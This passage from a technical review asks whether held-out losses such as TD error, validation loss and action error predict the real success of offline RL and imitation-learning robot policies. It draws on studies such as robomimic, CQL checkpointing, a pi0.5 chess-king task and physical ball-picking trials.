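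Memorisation can also make the weights ineffective. The weights are always positive, so the objective rewards a higher probability for every recorded action, including the bad ones. Normally the network has to compromise between the actions recorded in similar states, and the weights determine which actions it favours. But if camera noise makes every recorded state slightly different, a large enough network can fit each one separately. In the button example, it would then press the bad button in 80% of the recorded states whatever the value of $\beta$, just as plain cloning would.

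The study also tested actors that follow the slope of the critic's estimate while staying near the recorded action, much as TD3+BC does. These performed about as well as weighted actors, or better, in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. Overfitting is one explanation the study offers. Another is that weighted actors can only blend recorded actions, while actors that follow the critic can go somewhat beyond them.

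The critic can overfit even if the actor does not. Its training loss is the average square of the *temporal-difference (TD) error*,

$$\delta = Q(s,a) - \big(r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big) ,$$

the gap that each update tries to narrow. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) measures critic overfitting as the ratio of the TD error on unseen tuples to that on training tuples, with a ratio near 1 indicating little or none. Held-out action-prediction loss can miss the problem, because the actor may faithfully learn what a bad critic teaches it.

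*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) refitted the same sequence of critics with different numbers of samples and confirmed that more data reduces critic overfitting. Larger networks still performed better in that study, because the bias of small networks did more harm than overfitting. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) also found that larger networks reached lower TD errors on both training and validation data, and concluded that this is not overfitting in the classical sense. Unlike the fixed labels in supervised learning, a critic's targets contain its own estimates, so an update that improves the fit to the training tuples can shift the targets for unseen tuples and increase the error there.

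### Held-out TD error as a guide to return

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence for held-out TD error in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*. They studied why methods that learn by trial and error often get worse when they make many training updates per step of experience. To rule out poor exploration as the cause, they recorded the experience of one successful agent and trained new agents on this log, with 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per recorded step. In one task, a simulated fish swims to a target. More updates still led to lower returns on this task, even after they shuffled the log to keep the kind of data constant over time, and held-out TD error rose as returns fell.

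Li and colleagues then used several metrics to choose among the four update rates and ranked each choice by its actual return, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Choosing at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

| Metric used to choose | Swimming fish | Seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Held-out TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |

The advantage is large on the fish task but only about 0.10 over all seven tasks, roughly twice the standard errors of about 0.05. The fish task therefore makes the metric look better than it is.

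Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain how a critic can have a low TD error and very wrong values. Let $\Delta$ be the error in the critic's value estimate. The *Bellman error*, which is the TD error averaged over everything that could happen next, is

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big] .$$

Errors in the same direction cancel. With $\gamma=0.99$, a critic that overestimates every value by 100 has a Bellman error of 1 everywhere. A critic whose errors are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and average out over what comes next, also has an absolute Bellman error of 1. (The critic that is off by 100 everywhere still ranks all actions correctly, so accurate values aren't the same thing as a good policy either.)

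Gaps in the dataset can also hide errors in the critic. If the data include the step from $s$ to $s'$ but nothing that happens after $s'$, the critic's values for both states can be arbitrarily wrong and still give zero TD error, as long as they are consistent with each other. Held-out data with the same gap would not reveal the error.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots whose motion is deterministic. They estimated an expert's value from recordings of a noisy version of that expert. One method minimised the squared TD error directly. The other, *fitted Q-evaluation*, holds the target fixed while it fits the critic, updates the target, and repeats. On HalfCheetah with the lowest noise level, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 2.0 on test data, and fitted Q-evaluation had 1,376. But the average error in the values was 13% of the typical true value for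 fitted Q-evaluation and 36% for the direct method, so choosing by TD error would have picked the less accurate critic. However, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated among critics trained by one algorithm and scored on data from the policy under evaluation. Li and colleagues also compared runs of a single algorithm, which may be why held-out TD error did better in their experiments.

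Randomness in the environment creates another bias. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) write the expected squared TD error as the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. This variance depends on the critic, so it doesn't cancel when critics are compared.

In an example run of two steps without discounting, the first step leads with equal probability to a state where the run earns 10 or one where it earns nothing. A correct critic outputs 5 for the first step and then 10 or 0, so its squared TD error is 25 on the first step and zero on the second. A critic that outputs 5 and then 7.5 or 2.5 has a squared error of 6.25 on each step, half the total of the correct critic. Minimising held-out TD error therefore favours critics that understate the difference between good and bad situations.

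### The peak in conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, look for signs of trouble in the critic's average estimate instead of its error. Their workflow is mainly for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains the critic to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\delta^2\big] .$$

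The distribution $\mu$ assigns high probability to actions with high value estimates from the current critic. The first term lowers those estimates, the second raises the estimates for recorded actions, and the third is the usual TD error. An untried action therefore keeps a high estimate only if the rewards in the data support it.

When a policy's return is poor, Kumar and colleagues call the run overfit if its training objective is very low and underfit if the objective stays high. Return is unknown without rollouts, so they propose signs that a practitioner can track during training.

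The sign of overfitting is that the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the recorded tuples rises and then falls. It rises at first as credit for rewards spreads back to earlier steps. With too much training, CQL pushes the values of unrecorded actions so low that the recorded ones have the highest values almost everywhere. The actor then drifts back towards the behaviour policy, and the average falls. The rule is to keep the latest checkpoint at the peak, or sometimes the next one if the actor learns more slowly than the critic. For a simplified version of CQL that stores a separate value for each state and action, Kumar and colleagues prove that the average cannot fall while it is below the return achieved in the dataset.

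If this explanation is right, held-out action-prediction loss would improve as the return got worse, because a policy that drifts back to a mediocre behaviour policy gets better at predicting the behaviour policy's actions.

A high TD error or a high value of the conservative term is a sign of underfitting, particularly if a larger network lowers it. In a simulated task with up to 35 kinds of object, TD errors were between 1 and 2. Multiplying these by the task's 30 steps suggests value errors of 30 to 60, although the values of any two policies could differ by at most 30. A larger actor network and a change to the critic's training improved the success rate.

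The workflow's most striking results on real robots came from correcting underfitting. Kumar and colleagues trained a Sawyer arm on two tasks, putting a lid on a pot and opening a drawer, with 100 demonstrations for each. Standard CQL failed in all 12 trials of each task. Its average $Q$ had not fallen and its TD error was high, so they increased the actor's convolutional layers from three to nine. The arm then succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer. These results are good evidence for checking whether a network is too small, but they don't test the rule of stopping at the peak.

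That test used a WidowX arm and data from 200 attempts at picking up and placing an object, made by a noisy script that succeeded 35% of the time. The average $Q$ rose and then fell, and the rule selected the checkpoint at epoch 50. Kumar and colleagues also trained a version with an *information bottleneck*, which adds noise inside the critic to limit how much detail it can memorise.

| Successes in nine trials | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
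|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| CQL with bottleneck | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The steady decline in the first row fits the rule, but each checkpoint had only nine trials. If the checkpoints at epochs 50 and 75 were equally good, epoch 50 would still lead by at least the observed margin about one time in six by chance. The counts also begin at the peak, so they don't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have done as well. In simulation, where Kumar and colleagues could measure the return of every checkpoint, the checkpoints near the peak were close to the best of their runs.

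The rule assumes that the penalty for leaving the data is part of the value estimates and so spreads back through them. This is true of CQL and, with a small adjustment, of behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC). TD3+BC, BCQ and advantage-weighted regression apply their restrictions only to the current state, so Kumar and colleagues would not expect the same rise and fall. The rule also requires a reasonable penalty strength $\alpha$. CQL failed to prevent overestimation when $\alpha$ was 0.01 or below, and came close to imitation when $\alpha$ was very large. At $\alpha=50$ the average still peaked, but every checkpoint was poor.

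### Errors outside the dataset

Comparing a policy's actions on held-out states with the best actions, instead of the recorded ones, would resolve the conflict in the button example. Park and colleagues came close to this in the 2024 study by using the actions of trained expert policies in place of the best ones. They measured the squared distance between each policy's action and the expert's on training states, on validation states from the same dataset, and on the states the policy reached in its own rollouts.

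Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline on six D4RL tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand, and then let them continue learning through interaction. In many of the tasks, as return rose, the error fell on the policy's own states but not on training or validation states, where it often stayed flat. Even a held-out score with ideal labels would therefore not have shown the improvement. They conclude that current methods may already learn nearly the best possible policy on states like those in the dataset, and that performance often depends on how well the policy generalises to new states.

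The design favours this result to some extent, because interaction gives the agent new data from the states where its error improves. Choosing among policies trained on one fixed dataset is a different problem, but the study also includes a smaller experiment with purely offline cloning in a maze. One policy received the robot's position in the usual coordinates, and another received the same information after a reversible transformation. Their errors on training and validation states were nearly identical, but their success rates differed greatly, and the more successful policy had lower error on the states it reached.

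Park and colleagues also varied the amount of random noise in the actions of the expert that collected the data. Noisier data contained worse actions but covered more states, and return generally improved. Noise raises the lowest achievable action error, so choosing a dataset by its held-out action error could easily mean choosing one that gives a lower return.

The study acknowledges that a policy's error on the states it visits can mislead when several actions are equally good, even if the rollouts and expert needed to measure that error are available.

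### Estimating return from the dataset

*Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate a policy's return from recordings of a different policy. The classical approach, *importance sampling*, multiplies the ratios $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)$ along each recorded trajectory and weights the trajectory's return by the product, which gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce.

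This is unbiased but often useless for long tasks. Suppose the two-button choice comes up ten times in a row and the new policy always presses the good button. About one recorded trajectory in ten million contains ten good presses, and its weight is $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million. All others have weight zero. A dataset of 10,000 trajectories would almost certainly give an estimated return of zero for the best possible policy. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the variance of the standard estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps.

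Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these products by training a new critic for each candidate policy and averaging its estimates over the starting states. But the critic has its own network size, learning rate and training time to choose. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) points out that this replaces one selection problem with another that isn't obviously easier.

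Ranking policies doesn't require exact estimates of their returns. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained many policies with different settings, computed summary statistics for each from the logged data, and compared the resulting rankings with the policies' actual performance. When the learning algorithm and the method for estimating $Q$ were chosen carefully, the rankings were reliable enough to find policies close to the best. Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing two benchmark studies in which no off-policy method worked consistently across tasks and datasets. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) still follows the procedure of Paine and colleagues to select policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops.

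Recent work has made it easier to choose between critics. Van der Laan and colleagues compare candidate critics for the same policy in pairs on held-out tuples. For candidates $Q_i$ and $Q_j$, they compute

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(Q_i(s_t,a_t)-Q_j(s_t,a_t)\big)\,\delta_{i,t}\Big| ,$$

where $\delta_{i,t}$ is the TD error of $Q_i$ on tuple $t$, and subtract a penalty that grows with the difference between the two critics. The winner is the candidate whose worst score against any rival is lowest. Because the TD error is not squared, random variation in what happens next averages out.

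In the two-step example, the correct critic scores zero before the penalty. The two critics agree on the first step, so the large random errors there don't affect its score, and its TD error on the second step is zero. The critic that understates the difference scores 3.1. The penalty is the same for both, so the method picks the correct critic, which would have been rejected if selection used squared TD error. On Hopper, the method was often more accurate than a 2025 method that also uses the candidates to test one another, and the two methods performed similarly on a wider benchmark.

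The method chooses among candidate estimates of one policy's value, so it needs good candidates. Comparing ten policies still requires a reliable critic for each. The method's guarantee also holds only under a condition on the data and the policy. A weighted version removes this condition but has to estimate how often the policy would visit each recorded state.

Another option is to build a simulator from the recordings. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) predicts what happens next from the most similar recorded steps and uses this simulator to choose settings for an agent that will later learn in the real environment. The choice is sound only if the settings that work best in the simulator also work best in the real environment.

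Many researchers skip validation. Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, observe that standard offline algorithms usually run for a fixed number of updates and keep the final policy. When they can interact with the environment, they pause training at intervals to test the current policy and keep the best one. In one configuration, they set aside 50,000 of 1.5 million total steps for these tests. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a limited number of real environment steps between testing several offline-trained policies and training the promising ones further. This used the steps more effectively than committing to one policy at the start or giving every policy an equal share.

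## Simulated manipulation: success that rises while held-out loss rises

In a simulator, researchers can run every checkpoint from training and see which performs best. In manipulation, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss has often been one of the worst. The best-known evidence comes from the study behind robomimic, the software project that also re-ran offline methods on Hopper. That study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), compared six learning methods on recordings of people controlling robot arms.

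### The cost of choosing by validation loss

The operators steered simulated arms with smartphones while watching a video of the scene. The tasks included lifting a cube, fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square), and using one arm to take a hammer out of a closed container and hand it to a second arm (Transport). Mandlekar and colleagues held out 10% of the demonstrations. If a policy received the exact positions of the objects, they trained it for 200,000 updates and paused 40 times to run 50 rollouts each time. If it received camera images, they trained it for 300,000 updates and paused 30 times.

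The table compares three ways of choosing a checkpoint. The policy is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, and the demonstrations come from experienced operators. The numbers are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Task and input | Lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, object positions | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
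| Transport, object positions | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |
| Square, images | 35.3 | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| Transport, images | 0.0 | 58.7 | 72.0 |

The paper's text gives a single range, 10% to 100%, for the relative drop in success rate from the best checkpoint to either the one chosen by validation loss or the last one. In the full results, which also include a network without memory, choosing by validation loss lowered the best success rate by 57% to 100%, and keeping the last checkpoint lowered it by 12% to 35%. The 50% to 100% range that some later papers quote therefore fits only the drop from choosing by validation loss.

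Even the smaller gap is probably exaggerated. The "best" checkpoint is the one with the highest of 30 or 40 measured success rates, and with only 50 rollouts per measurement, the highest is likely to overstate the checkpoint's true success rate. If the last 20 checkpoints on Square all had a true success rate of 74%, the best of their 20 measurements would still average about 85%, which is as high as the 84% in the table. Chance variation of this size cannot explain a checkpoint that succeeds 7% of the time.

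Holding out more data did not make validation loss a good way to choose checkpoints. When Mandlekar and colleagues held out 30% of the demonstrations, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7% of Square rollouts and 0.7% of Transport rollouts, while the best checkpoints reached 80.7% and 64.0%. The main problem was therefore that the loss reached its minimum too early, rather than measurement noise. The minimum usually came between the 100th and 300th epoch of runs that lasted 2,000 epochs with object positions or 600 with images. In many runs, validation loss then rose substantially while the success rate kept climbing.

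LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning, includes an example script that computes a Diffusion Policy's loss on part of a dataset. Its developers recommend computing this loss for debugging and for checking whether a policy is learning at all, but they too advise against judging performance by it.

### Overconfidence that never reaches the robot

Robomimic's policies overfitted by the textbook standard, but their actions did not necessarily get worse. Each policy outputs a mixture of five Gaussians, and its held-out loss can rise just because the standard deviations have become too small.

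In the rollouts, Mandlekar and colleagues replaced all the learned standard deviations with 0.0001, so the policy picked one of the five Gaussians and executed almost exactly its mean. Overconfident standard deviations could therefore raise the validation loss by any amount without changing how the arm moved. The paper does not report held-out action error, which would show how much of the rise came from overconfidence and how much from worse predictions.

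A squared-error loss can also pick the wrong checkpoint, so overconfidence cannot be the only cause. *Distilling Motion Planner Augmented Policies into Visual Control Policies for Robot Manipulation* (2021) cloned a planner-based policy into one that acts from camera images, using only a squared-error loss. In one task, a simulated arm had to fit the fourth leg into a table without hitting the other three. Lower error on the held-out tenth of the data did not necessarily mean a higher success rate. The researchers therefore ran 30 episodes after each epoch and kept the first policy that succeeded in all of them, which they found after 24 of 140 epochs. This evidence is weaker than robomimic's because it comes from one task, and because a policy with a true success rate of 90% would still pass all 30 episodes about 4% of the time.

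### Signs of overfitting that did hurt

Some other robomimic results suggest that overfitting made the policies worse at their tasks. Adding two layers of 1,024 units to the recurrent network lowered the success rate on Transport from 71.3% to 58.7%. With demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill, the same change lowered it from 65.3% to 46.0%. The differences on Square were small. Mandlekar and colleagues take this as a sign that an oversized network can overfit the recorded actions. However, size is not harmful in itself, since shrinking the recurrent layer from 400 units to 100 lowered success on Transport even more, from 71.3% to 47.3%.

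Giving the policy more information could also lower its success rate. When the input included the velocities of the gripper and its fingers, success fell from 84.0% to 42.7% on Square and from 71.3% to 8.7% on Transport. The extra input affected image-based policies much less. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that the drop came from overfitting to unnecessary information.

Another possible explanation is that the policy relies on the gripper's current velocity, which is a good clue to the operator's next command in both training and held-out demonstrations. Such a policy could predict held-out actions better and still fail, because in a rollout the velocity reflects the policy's own earlier commands. The previous explanation has the opposite consequence for held-out error, so comparing this error for the two sets of inputs would help to distinguish them.

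The effect of random cropping is easier to interpret. Randomly shifting each camera image by a few pixels during training makes individual frames harder to memorise. Without the shifts, success fell from 82.0% to 43.3% on Square and from 72.0% to 46.7% on Transport.

These experiments compare policies from separate training runs, while the table compares checkpoints within a run, so both results can hold. A better-chosen network or random cropping might have improved a policy, but stopping that policy's training at the lowest validation loss may still make it worse.

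### A pretrained model learns to move a chess king

The chess experiment from the start of this report repeats the test with a much larger, pretrained model and far more rollouts. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, updating 2.7 billion of its 4.1 billion parameters. The task was to move a king between two named squares on an otherwise empty board. A program generated the demonstrations, imitating a human operator with misjudged distances, corrections, missed grasps and a different tempo in each episode.

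Kripner and Straka trained on between 100 and 10,000 successful demonstrations and held out 30 more. They ran each model 1,000 times, so success rates between 30% and 60% have a 95% interval of about three percentage points either way. The table shows the results after 165,000 updates, which they report is one pass through the largest dataset. The numbers of passes through the smaller datasets are calculated from that figure.

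| Demonstrations | Approximate passes through the data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9.9% |
| 316 | 32 | 22.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 31.7% |
| 3,200 | 3 | 39.7% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 60.2% |

With 100 demonstrations, one pass through the data takes about 1,650 updates, so validation loss reached its minimum soon after the first pass, at around 2,000 updates. No model succeeded before about 4,000 updates, however many demonstrations it was trained on.

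Whether the policy trained on 100 demonstrations overfitted depends on the measure. Its flow-matching loss on held-out episodes got much worse, but its error in predicting held-out actions fell throughout training. The two measures can diverge because the loss gives heavy weight to nearly clean actions. Longer training never reduced success by more than the measurement noise.

Repeating demonstrations helped, but less than new ones would have. A smaller dataset worked as well as a larger one until training had gone through the smaller one once, and worse after that. After 9,000 updates, training on 1,000 demonstrations gave a success rate of 10%, and training on 10,000 gave 11%. By 165,000 updates, the gap was almost 30 percentage points.

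The amount of data did not limit performance to the 60% that $\pi_{0.5}$ reached either. An earlier model, $\pi_0$, reached 78% with the same number of demonstrations and updates, using its standard training settings. Both the model and the training settings differed, so the result does not show which caused the gap.

The same project produced a clear case of harmful memorisation in a network that did not choose actions. Kripner and Straka wanted the policy to learn from its own attempts, so they trained a value function to estimate how well an attempt was going. A large version memorised its training episodes in two passes and did no better than chance on new ones. A smaller version, trained for one pass, ranked a successful new episode above a failed one 85% of the time four seconds into the episodes, before the arm had grasped the king.

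Held-out data exposed a real fault here because the value function had to make useful predictions about unseen episodes. But a good held-out score did not guarantee a better policy. Kripner and Straka used the smaller value function to label 1,000 attempts by a policy, then trained a new policy on these attempts and 1,000 demonstrations. The new policy succeeded in 30.0% of trials, compared with 29.9% for a policy trained on the demonstrations alone.

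### Similar action errors and very different success rates

Held-out action error fell during each chess run, but it was little use for comparing runs. After about 79,000 updates, the error was between 22 and 24 mm for all five dataset sizes, while success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

A high noise floor could produce this pattern. The scripted operator varies its tempo, so no policy can predict exactly where the arm will be a second or two later. If the arm moves at 10 cm per second and the policy runs a fifth of a second late, the predicted position is 20 mm from the recorded one even if the policy is following the right path. This timing error may do no harm, but an error of a few millimetres in the grasp can knock the king over.

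Suppose the floor is 21 mm and the reported errors are root-mean-square values. Squared errors add, so a total of 22 mm leaves 6.6 mm for the policy's own error, and a total of 24 mm leaves 11.6 mm. A 9% difference in the total would then correspond to a 76% difference in the part that training can improve. With 30 held-out episodes, the total could also be hard to measure precisely enough to detect that 9% difference.

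Averaging over the whole movement also hides differences between its stages. The policies learned to touch the king first, then to grip and lift it, and finally to place it. Placing was still improving at the end of the longest runs. About a third of all trials ended when the king toppled. The model also learned to predict which stage of the movement it was in, and its accuracy on held-out demonstrations was another measure that levelled off early. It was close to its final value after about 4,000 updates, when the success rate had barely begun to rise.

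The study plots validation loss and action error for checkpoints trained at a constant learning rate, but the success rates come from models trained further with a falling rate. The errors of these final models might spread more widely than the checkpoints' 22 to 24 mm. With 100 demonstrations, the validation-loss minimum is still a poor place to stop training, because no model succeeded that early. The study also covers only one task, with one training run per setting, so the size of the mismatch between loss and success could differ elsewhere.

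### Large swings between neighbouring checkpoints

The *learning rate* sets how far each update moves the network's parameters. Kripner and Straka trained at a constant rate, saved a checkpoint after 90% of the planned updates, and then continued from it while lowering the rate to zero, a stage called a *cool-down*. With 10,000 demonstrations, success rose from 29% of trials before the cool-down to 60% after it.

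The falling learning rate does not account for all 31 points, because the cool-down also adds about 16,500 updates. When training continued at the constant rate for the same number of updates, success rose by 20 points to 49%, which leaves 11 points for the cool-down itself. That 20-point rise came in the last tenth of an ordinary run. Success at the constant learning rate rose and fell during training by much more than chance would explain over 1,000 trials. Early stopping based on these success rates would have selected a model 18 points below what the run could reach with a cool-down. Even accurate rollouts can therefore lead researchers to the wrong choice if they compare checkpoints before the cool-down.

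In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute such swings to the randomness of training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of data, so the update moves the parameters partly in the right direction and partly at random. The random part barely changes the prediction of a single action, but its effects can build up over the hundreds of steps in a rollout.

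Their experiments used simulated walking and running robots instead of manipulation, and they made the learning problem as easy as they could. The expert was a neural network that always took the same action in the same state, the simulator had no randomness, and the dataset contained 1,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each. The learner used the same kind of network as the expert. On Walker2d, held-out action error fell smoothly, but return swung widely during training, sometimes from one update to the next.

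Block and colleagues then took a checkpoint with a high return and changed its parameters slightly in two directions that a training update might have taken. The held-out error changed smoothly across this small region, but the return varied sharply, with good and bad policies close together.

These policies did not overfit in the predictive sense. The swings persisted even when every update used new expert runs, which left nothing to memorise. Dropout, larger weight penalties and data augmentation, which are common remedies for overfitting, did not remove the swings. Making each batch 16 times larger or lowering the learning rate early reduced them but slowed training considerably.

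A cheaper remedy was to average the parameters over the course of training. After each update, the program moves a second set of parameters, $\tilde\theta$, a small step $\gamma$ towards the current ones:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1} .$$

Training continues from $\theta$ as usual, and the robot uses $\tilde\theta$. In all the experiments by Block and colleagues, this average reduced the swings considerably and never made the policy worse. However, averaging from the very start of training or updating the average too rarely could fail or slow progress.

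They explain the effect with a policy that has a single parameter. Its best value is $\mu$, and each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\theta_t - \mu + w_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w_t$ is random noise with variance 1. The return is high while $\theta$ stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of $\mu$ and collapses beyond it. A walking robot might have such a cliff if the expert leans almost far enough to fall over.

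With $\eta = 0.1$, the parameter keeps moving around $\mu$ with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the cliff is at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the policy is past it at 38% of the updates. An average with $\gamma = 0.01$ has a standard deviation of only 0.07 and is past the cliff about 0.3% of the time. If the held-out actions contain the same noise, the expected held-out loss is 0.526 for the ordinary parameter and 0.502 for the average. Averaging thus reduces the loss by less than 5%, but it turns a policy that often fails into one that almost never does.

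A lower learning rate also makes the parameter settle closer to $\mu$, which is why a cool-down and averaging can have much the same effect. In the chess study, averaging the parameters over the last tenth of the run with 10,000 demonstrations gave a success rate of 57%, close to the 60% from the cool-down.

These swings limit how far a practitioner can rely on the agreement seen on running robots. Arnob and colleagues found that held-out error distinguished policies trained on 5,000 samples from those trained on a million, but Block and colleagues found that, on the same kind of robot, it could not distinguish one checkpoint from its neighbours. The size of the swings also depends on the task, and they were milder on two other simulated robots, Ant and Humanoid. Block and colleagues credit a colleague, Daniel Pfrommer, with independent checks on two further systems, where the effect was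 harmless for a simulated quadcopter but less so for diffusion policies on PushT, a manipulation task in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block into place.

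## Real robots: held-out scores compared with physical trials

Few studies have checked held-out scores against success on a physical robot, because the comparison takes hundreds of rollouts. In the most detailed one, which used the ball-picking arm, Cowling compared the held-out scores of 82 checkpoints with the results of 930 of the 1,340 rollouts.

### Four policies and five amounts of data

Cowling trained four types of policy. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model, and the much larger $\pi_{0.5}$ started from networks pretrained on other robot recordings. Each type was trained on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with every smaller set contained in the larger ones. Most combinations of policy type and dataset size had two to four training runs that differed only in their random seed. Diffusion Policy appears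 twice because Cowling also trained it on a copy of the demonstrations with the motionless frames at the start removed.

The table gives successes and rollouts from Cowling's main comparison.

| Demonstrations | ACT | $\pi_{0.5}$ | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy, trimmed | Diffusion Policy, untrimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/40 | 16/40 | 2/40 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| 25 | 11/40 | 28/40 | 4/40 | 6/20 | 1/20 |
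| 50 | 18/40 | 27/40 | 21/40 | 25/50 | 0/20 |
| 100 | 37/40 | 30/40 | 14/40 | 6/30 | 0/30 |
| 200 | 35/40 | 29/40 | 15/40 | 12/30 | 2/20 |

Cowling's held-out action error is an average absolute difference in joint position. It covers only the steps the robot would execute before predicting again, which is 100 steps for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, and 24 for Diffusion Policy.

### The number of demonstrations as a confounder

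Within each type of policy, checkpoints with lower action error tended to succeed more often. The rank correlation between error and success was weakest for untrimmed Diffusion Policy (−0.23) and strongest for ACT (−0.88). The ACT result appears to strongly support using the score with that policy.

However, the number of demonstrations affects both action error and success rate. Its logarithm had a correlation of −0.95 to −0.99 with action error for every type of policy, so sorting checkpoints by error is nearly the same as sorting them by how much data they trained on. To test whether error predicts success beyond this, Cowling simulated rollouts in which all checkpoints of one type with the same number of demonstrations succeeded with the same probability, their pooled success rate, and drew new results 5,000 times. Any correlation between error and success in these simulations comes from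 the number of demonstrations alone.

| Policy | Measured correlation | Expected from the number of demonstrations (95% range) | Correlation among policies with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
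| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

All five measured correlations are well within the expected range. The number of demonstrations each policy trained on could alone have predicted success about as well as the held-out errors.

Held-out error and physical success probably improve together because more demonstrations cover the table more densely. Cowling located the balls in the camera images and found that the median distance from a held-out green ball to the nearest training one fell from 19 mm with 12 demonstrations to 5 mm with 200. A policy that has trained on a similar ball position should be better at both predicting the operator's actions and picking up the ball. The error therefore does measure learning, but a held-out score isn't needed to choose 200 demonstrations over 12.

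Training loss is misleading even in this easy comparison. On the 12 demonstrations that all the policies had trained on, lower loss went with *lower* success, with correlations between loss and success of +0.86 for ACT, +0.67 for SmolVLA and +0.51 for $\pi_{0.5}$. A policy trained on only those 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly.

### Policies trained on the same demonstrations

Practitioners are more likely to need to choose between policies trained on the same data. The last column of the table gives no evidence that held-out action error helps with this choice, since none of the five correlations differs significantly from zero.

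The rollouts may be too noisy to reveal a weak relationship. For a policy with a true success rate of 50%, the rate measured over ten rollouts has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. If the true success rates of different seeds have a standard deviation of 5 points, even a score that matched them perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with the measured rates, and 20 checkpoints are too few to detect that reliably. For ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$, Cowling found no clear differences between seeds, so there was little variation for a score to predict.

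SmolVLA provides a better test because its seeds' success rates differed by more than chance would readily explain ($p = 0.04$). With 200 demonstrations, the four seeds succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of their ten rollouts, but their held-out action errors differed by only about 1%.

### Comparing different types of policy

Across types, policies with lower action error tended to succeed less often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between action error and success was +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts across all data sizes.

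The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks, because it comes from five entries, and 5 of the 120 possible orderings would give a correlation at least as high. A bigger problem is that the policies were scored over different numbers of steps, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. In this comparison, the number of scored steps alone has a rank correlation of +0.74 with success. Scoring every policy over the same 24 steps would remove this problem, and Cowling lists this as future work.

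Cowling also suggests that ACT's error may be high partly because ACT averages plausible motions while the other policies choose between them. This cannot explain why ACT's error is the highest, because choosing the wrong one of two reasonable motions would increase the other policies' errors.

The fairest comparison is between SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, because both errors are measured over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%. Policies with similar action error can differ greatly in performance, and this comparison is better evidence of that than the +0.90 figure.

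Two other groups have compared validation error with real trials of publicly released policies. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups, and used validation error as the baseline. Its six checkpoints included three from one training run of RT-1, an early large robot policy, saved at the beginning, after 15% of training and at convergence. The real robot had to pick up a can, move one object near another, and open and close drawers, with 54 to 75 trials per task.

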